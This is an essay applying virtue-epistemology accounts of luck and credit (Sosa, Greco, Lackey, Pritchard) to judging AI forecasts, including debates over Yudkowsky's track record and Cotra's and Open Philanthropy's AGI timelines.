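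Suppose that in 2024 a forecaster worked out carefully that AI would pass a certain test in late 2026. A chip shortage then slowed training by a year, an unexpected algorithm made up the lost time, and AI passed the test when she had predicted. Unlike Clara, she made no mistakes, but she was right because two surprises cancelled out. Sosa would call this a lucky success. The luck doesn't make her less skilled, so a judge should still expect her next forecast to be good. The expert who saw in 2015 that Go programs still played at an amateur level, and expected to wait ten more years, was adroit without being accurate.

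Sosa's test depends on the word "because", which Greco (2004) tries to explain in *Knowledge as Credit for True Belief*. Every event has many causes, and people usually single out one that is abnormal or that matters for their purposes. Sparks can explain a fire in most places, but not in a welding shop, where sparks are common. Greco similarly holds that a person deserves credit for a true belief when their reliable abilities are an important part of the explanation of why they got it right.

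He illustrates this with two catches by the baseball player Ken Griffey Jr. In one, Griffey runs at full speed, leaps and catches the ball. In the other, he trips, and the ball bounces off his head and into his glove. Both catches count, but he deserves credit only for the first. In Gettier's stories, something equally odd explains the success. Smith was right because of the coins in his own pocket, not because of his good reasons. Hsu's experience with Deep Blue likewise does little to explain his correct forecast about Go.

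In effect, Greco holds that veritic luck removes credit but evidential luck does not, so the scientist who happened to review the AlphaGo paper still deserves credit.

People can still disagree about which cause matters most. Bucky Dent, a weak hitter for the New York Yankees, knocked the Boston Red Sox out of the play-offs with a home run that, Greco says, would have been a routine out in any other ballpark. Boston fans call it luck, while Yankees fans point out that Dent hit the ball and was strong enough to get it there. Moravec's defenders and Yudkowsky disagree in a similar way about whether computing power or algorithms matters more. The Boston fans at least use a good kind of argument, a counterfactual check on what would have happened in another ballpark.

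Greco later abandoned this account. According to *Greco's explanatory salience contextualism revisited* (2023), he could not find a way to measure how much of a success a person's abilities must explain, and the account gave the wrong answer about fake barns, discussed below. A judge of forecasts has the same measurement problem. She can say that a success was mostly earned or mostly lucky, but any exact percentage would be invented.

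### Forecasts repeated on trust

Many people who make correct forecasts got them from somebody else. Lackey (2008), in *Knowledge and credit*, uses a similar case to argue that a person can know something without deserving credit for being right. Morris, at the train station in Chicago, asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. She is a lifelong resident and tells him it is two blocks east. Lackey thinks Morris clearly knows where the tower is, but he is right because of her knowledge of Chicago and hardly at all because of his own abilities.

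Wayne Riggs replied that a man who unthinkingly accepts whatever a stranger says does not know. Greco replied that if Morris does know, he deserves credit for being able to tell good testimony from bad. Lackey accepts that Morris would notice if the woman were drunk or said the tower was in France, but he could not have distinguished her from a sober adult with a poor sense of direction. If knowledge required the ability to make that distinction, nobody could learn a fellow passenger's name by asking her, and small children could learn very little from their teachers.

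Greco and Riggs also argued that credit can be shared, as it is in a team. Lackey answers with a case that philosophers have used since the 1970s. Fiona drives past a barn and correctly believes that it is one, not knowing that it is the only real barn among the fake fronts that nearby farmers have put up. Most defenders of the credit view say that Fiona does not know it is a barn and deserves no credit. But her eyesight did far more to give her a true belief than Morris's judgement did for him, so any notion of credit broad enough to cover Morris ought to cover Fiona too.

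In *Two problems of easy credit*, Riggs separates credit as praise from credit as attributability, which means that a success belongs to a person whether or not it is impressive. The distinction seems helpful for forecasts. Suppose a newspaper columnist repeated Steinhardt's 2022 forecasts of AI test scores, which turned out well. The columnist published a correct forecast, and perhaps knew it was a good one, but Steinhardt deserves the praise for working it out.

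The columnist can still earn praise for choosing his source. If he had read Steinhardt's reasons and preferred them to those of more famous forecasters, he chose with some skill. If he would have repeated whichever professor he phoned first, he was in Morris's position. Either way, a judge should not count his forecast, or those of any other columnists who copied Steinhardt's, as further evidence for Steinhardt's method.

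### Skill and luck as separate tests

Pritchard (2012), in *Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology*, argues that defining knowledge by ability does not exclude luck, though philosophers who define it this way usually hope it will, and that a definition based on excluding luck does not guarantee ability.

Temp takes the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading moves at random. A hidden helper controls the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore always true and could not easily be false, but he does not know the temperature, because the room's temperature follows the reading when it should be the other way round. Barney has the opposite problem. Like Fiona, he is looking at the one real barn among fakes. His eyesight works properly, but he could very easily have looked at a fake.

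Pritchard therefore proposes two conditions. The belief must be safe, and its success must be creditable "to a significant degree" to the person's abilities. Temp fails the ability condition and Barney fails the safety condition. Someone like Morris passes both if the passers-by are mostly honest. He used some judgement, and Pritchard does not require that judgement to be the main reason he was right.

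A forecaster can fail either test. Suppose a blogger picks release dates for AI models by rolling dice, and a manager at an AI company secretly schedules its releases to match. The blogger is always right but has no skill at forecasting. Or suppose an engineer finds a leaked test score for an unreleased model on a forum where every other leaked score that week is fake, and she forecasts correctly from it. She reasoned well from a true score, but she could easily have picked a fake one.

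Someone who only wants accurate dates should follow the blogger, as long as the manager keeps helping, and be wary of the engineer until she finds a better forum. Pritchard makes a related point about the philosopher Edward Craig's idea that people first needed a concept of knowledge to pick out good informants. A "reliable informant" can be someone with a reliable ability or someone whose information will not mislead you, and these need not be the same person.

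Pritchard has since shifted his attention from luck to risk. In *Anti-risk Virtue Epistemology* (2020), he points out that people judge luck by looking back and risk by looking forward. A judge can therefore assess the risk in a forecast that is still open, like *AI 2027*, but she must say which bad outcome she means. *AI 2027* has a high risk of being wrong about the year, but a lower risk of being wrong that AI will take over much of AI research within several years.

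This change also helps cautious forecasters. A forecaster who almost published nothing could easily have failed to make a correct forecast. That is no reason to call her correct forecast lucky, because publishing nothing would not have been a mistake.

### Credit for the claim, the method and the person

These philosophers ask whether a person knows a particular thing. A judge of forecasts also wants to know what to rely on next time, so she needs to credit the claim, the method and the person separately. Credit for a claim records that it was right, and a precise claim that few people expected deserves more. Credit for a method is a reason to use it again. Credit for a person is a reason to listen to that person's next forecast, even if it uses a different method.

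| Case | Claim | Method | Person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu on Go | Yes | None for brute force | A little, for seeing that a win was closer than most experts thought |
| The Year of the Monkey forecaster | Yes | None | None |
| The expert who in 2015 expected ten more years | No | Some | Some |
| Someone who uses a trend chart one year and a horoscope the next, and is right with the chart | Yes | Yes, for the chart | Little |
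| Someone who is right many times but cannot say how | Yes | None that others can use | Yes |
| The columnist who repeated Steinhardt | Yes | Yes, for Steinhardt's method | Only for choosing his source |

Greco insists that the reliability must belong to the person because someone can pick up a good method by accident or trust good evidence on a whim, as the example of the person who switches between charts and horoscopes shows. A forecaster who cannot explain her success resembles the chicken-sexer, whom philosophers imagine reliably telling male chicks from female ones without being able to give reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether the chicken-sexer knows the chicks' sex. A judge can give the forecaster credit if she has been right often enough on questions that did not all depend on the same trend, but nobody can correct or copy what she does.

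A forecaster can also have good reasons and not use them. In Greco's example, Charlie has excellent reasons to believe that he will catch his connecting flight in Chicago, but he ignores them and believes it only because he longs to see his fiancée. Similarly, an investor might have METR's charts on his desk but predict that AI will soon do month-long tasks because he has put his savings into chip companies. If he is right, his claim and METR's charts deserve credit, but he does not. We can find out whether he used the charts by asking whether he would have changed his forecast if they had shown something else.

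That question is hard to answer about other people, and sometimes about oneself. In the discussion under Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Kokotajlo recalled replacing each number in Cotra's spreadsheet with the one he thought right and getting a median of about 2030. A commenter asked why he didn't admit that he had started with an intuition and then looked for numbers to fit it. Kokotajlo thought that working with the model had changed his intuitions rather than the reverse, but said it was hard to attribute this exactly. He agreed that people generally tend to fit models to their intuitions.

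Kokotajlo's account is believable, but a judge cannot confirm it from the final spreadsheet, which would look the same under either order of events. Dated drafts would help. If he had written down his guess before opening the spreadsheet, readers could see how much the model changed it.

### Yudkowsky's record

Disputes about credit matter most when people want to know whom to trust on a question they cannot judge themselves. Yudkowsky did more than almost anyone to persuade people that AI could cause human extinction, and by 2022 he was saying that it almost certainly would. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) used six examples to argue that people should not give Yudkowsky's estimate more weight than that of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time.

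He regarded two of them as fairly clear-cut:

- In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought that it would probably destroy humanity unless superintelligence came first.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third example is more open to dispute. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement using a few deep insights and little computing power to build an AI that rapidly improved itself. Garfinkel thought the next decade of AI, which used enormous amounts of computation and data, had counted against this. He also thought Yudkowsky had twice treated an argument for AI risk as much stronger than it was, and he complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken these mistakes into account.

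Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and said a fuller review would give a better impression. He noted that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, had since disowned his work from before 2003, and did not ask anyone to defer to him. He also thought there was about an even chance he would have to correct something in the post.

A selective list like this cannot show how often Yudkowsky is right. Six failures could come from eight predictions or eighty. But the list can refute the idea that his record is nearly perfect, and that was close to what Garfinkel needed, because he was arguing against giving Yudkowsky special trust.

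Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that Garfinkel had judged Yudkowsky by the wrong standard. He thought most people without such failures had made no big claims, and that for anyone who breaks new ground "a mixed track record is the price of entry". He also thought hindsight makes it hard to appreciate how difficult it was to come up with the arguments for AI risk.

Greco's model of skill partly supports Ngo. According to a review of Greco's book *Achieving Knowledge*, his example of a skilled person is the baseball player Derek Jeter, who could get hits more often than most professionals. Even Jeter failed more often than he succeeded, so a list of his failures would not show that he lacked skill. But baseball scorers record every attempt, and nobody has done that for Yudkowsky's forecasts, so neither side can calculate his success rate.

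Garfinkel answered that there are two questions, whether Yudkowsky is unusually innovative and whether people should give his probabilities unusual weight. He agreed with Ngo on the first. On the second, he thought it mattered a great deal whether the risk was 5 per cent or 99 per cent, now that his readers took the risk seriously.

Ngo doubted that the exact number mattered much. He gave the example of a project whose value depends on a few of Yudkowsky's main claims. Suppose Yudkowsky gives these claims a 90 per cent chance of being true and everyone else gives them 10 per cent. A donor who thinks Yudkowsky is twice as confident as he should be halves his figure to 45 per cent, then gives it 30 per cent of the weight and everyone else's figure the other 70 per cent. The result is 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20 per cent. This makes the project about twice as valuable as it would be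 if the donor ignored Yudkowsky, and Ngo thought a factor of two rarely affects whether to fund something so uncertain.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, thought the differences were often far larger. If AI were 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone, preventing a pandemic that could end humanity would make a lasting difference in only one case in 10,000. If the chance were below 50 per cent, it would do so in more than half of cases. Ngo replied that donors should divide their money among competing views and spend each share on the projects that view ranks highest, instead of averaging probabilities. Shah pointed out that the weights still matter under that plan, since cutting the weight on Yudkowsky's view from 50 to 30 per cent would move a fifth of the money. Shah seems right, so donors have to face Garfinkel's question whichever method they choose.

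In a comment during a debate with Christiano, Yudkowsky named people he thought had made bold, correct predictions about AI. He included himself, claiming that he had done better than Hanson, judging by how events turned out, and had seen the importance of AGI earlier than most. He also credited Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, with predicting that deep learning would work and that he could win at Go, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, with predicting that making neural networks larger would be enough to produce GPT-2 and GPT-3.

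One critic objected that such claims are too open to interpretation to count as a forecasting record. Someone else noted that this critic had welcomed Garfinkel's list, which was no more precise. The critic answered that if a person without a scored record says he has anticipated events well, it is fair to point out what he got wrong. That is reasonable, but then it is also fair for admirers to point out what he got right.

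Events since 2022 have supported Yudkowsky on some questions. He gave a 16 per cent chance of an olympiad gold medal, twice Christiano's figure, so the result favours his view by two to one. He also said that Cotra's dates were too late, and the measurements so far support this. But companies have needed more and more computing power, so the basement scenario now looks even less likely.

Yudkowsky deserves a lot of credit for raising the question of AI risk early, and anyone looking for arguments to take seriously should read him. But Garfinkel is right that this credit does not extend to Yudkowsky's near-certainty of extinction. Nothing that has happened so far could confirm a probability that high, and his most definite early predictions erred in the same direction by being too dramatic and too soon.

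### The dispute over Open Philanthropy

In December 2025 Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra wrote her report. He argued that its staff had reached bad beliefs about AI by bad reasoning and had used them to decide whom to fund. His examples were Cotra's median of 30 years and a report by Joe Carlsmith that put the risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI at about 5 per cent. He asked people who knew the foundation to show him evidence against this view.

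One reply came from the person who had overseen its work on AI risk from 2016 to 2022. This person had once seen at least a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2036, and now saw a chance above 50 per cent by about 2031. They accepted that the earlier forecast might count as bad, but denied that bad predictions prove bad decisions. A trader can buy the right shares and protect herself against losses without knowing exactly what the price will be. This person had thought a 10 to 50 per cent chance by 2036 was reason enough to act urgently, and had spent much of their time on what to do if only three, five or ten years were left.

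Other replies supported this defence. One pointed to a 2016 document in which Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy said he would not have given AI such high priority unless he thought transformative AI had a more than 10 per cent chance of arriving within 20 years. Another writer, whose research the foundation had funded, recalled that its staff once declined to share an opinion because they did not want researchers to adapt their work to it.

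Yudkowsky was unmoved and compared the foundation to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship who tells everyone there is a 10 per cent chance it will go down within a week, while someone else tries to get them into the lifeboats. He also suspected that researchers had learned what their funders wanted to hear.

A decision can deserve credit even when the forecast behind it does not, because a good plan may work under many different dates. But defending the decision this way requires evidence about what the money achieved, and the replies contain more about what the staff intended. Yudkowsky's suspicion has the same weakness, since he didn't estimate how many researchers had shaped their work to please the foundation.

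Cotra's method deserves more credit than the date she forecast. In the same discussion, Kokotajlo confirmed that he saw his forecasts of early AGI as building on her work. Another participant thought he was giving her too much credit, because his models were obviously different from hers. Yudkowsky thought that nothing sound could be built on her work. But Cotra had shown people which quantities to estimate, and others then measured the growth in computation and found her error. Her method deserves some credit for making that error easy to find.

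One participant went further and denied that Cotra's date had clearly aged worse than Yudkowsky's. They guessed that she would have given about 2056 for an AI that could kill everyone and run the economy by itself. They inferred a date of about 2028 for Yudkowsky from two half-joking statements, an even-odds bet he made with Caplan in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030, and a December 2022 tweet about whether a child conceived then would live to see kindergarten. The participant thought that Yudkowsky would look better if such an AI came before 2037, and Cotra if it came later.

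The simple midpoint between 2028 and 2056 is 2042, but 2037 is the midpoint if one compares waiting times in proportion, counting from 2020. The two waits are then 8 and 36 years, and a wait of 17 years is about twice the first and half the second. Both methods are reasonable, but they give different winners if the AI arrives between 2037 and 2042, so the two sides should agree on one now.

Yudkowsky objected that he had never offered a date. By his own summary, he had told Cotra that nobody knew, that her premises were false, and that if he had to say which way she was wrong, her date was too late. This should count as a directional forecast, and it has done well so far. But it was much safer than naming a year, so it deserves less credit than a correct year would.

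The participant also argued that Cotra deserves credit for pushing against people who expected AGI very soon. They mentioned *AI 2027* and Anthropic, which had predicted AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses" by early 2027. At the time, the participant gave about a 55 per cent chance that an AI able to kill everyone would arrive by 2037. The evidence since then has mostly favoured earlier dates but has not settled the question.

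If the very early dates prove wrong and AI arrives in 2038, Cotra's forecast of 2050 will still be 12 years late, even if other people's forecasts were worse. It is also unclear whether she was mainly arguing against early dates. Another participant recalled that in 2020 many of her readers expected AI even later than she did, and that her report moved them towards earlier dates. If so, she deserves credit for moving them in the right direction, but not for restraining enthusiasts who became prominent several years later.

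She could still earn credit for the later date if it proves right for the reasons she gave. If transformative AI arrives around 2045 because companies can no longer afford to train larger models, she will have been partly right about the cause, though spending slowed too soon in her model. If it arrives around 2045 because a war destroys the factories that make advanced chips, her date will look good for a reason unrelated to her argument.
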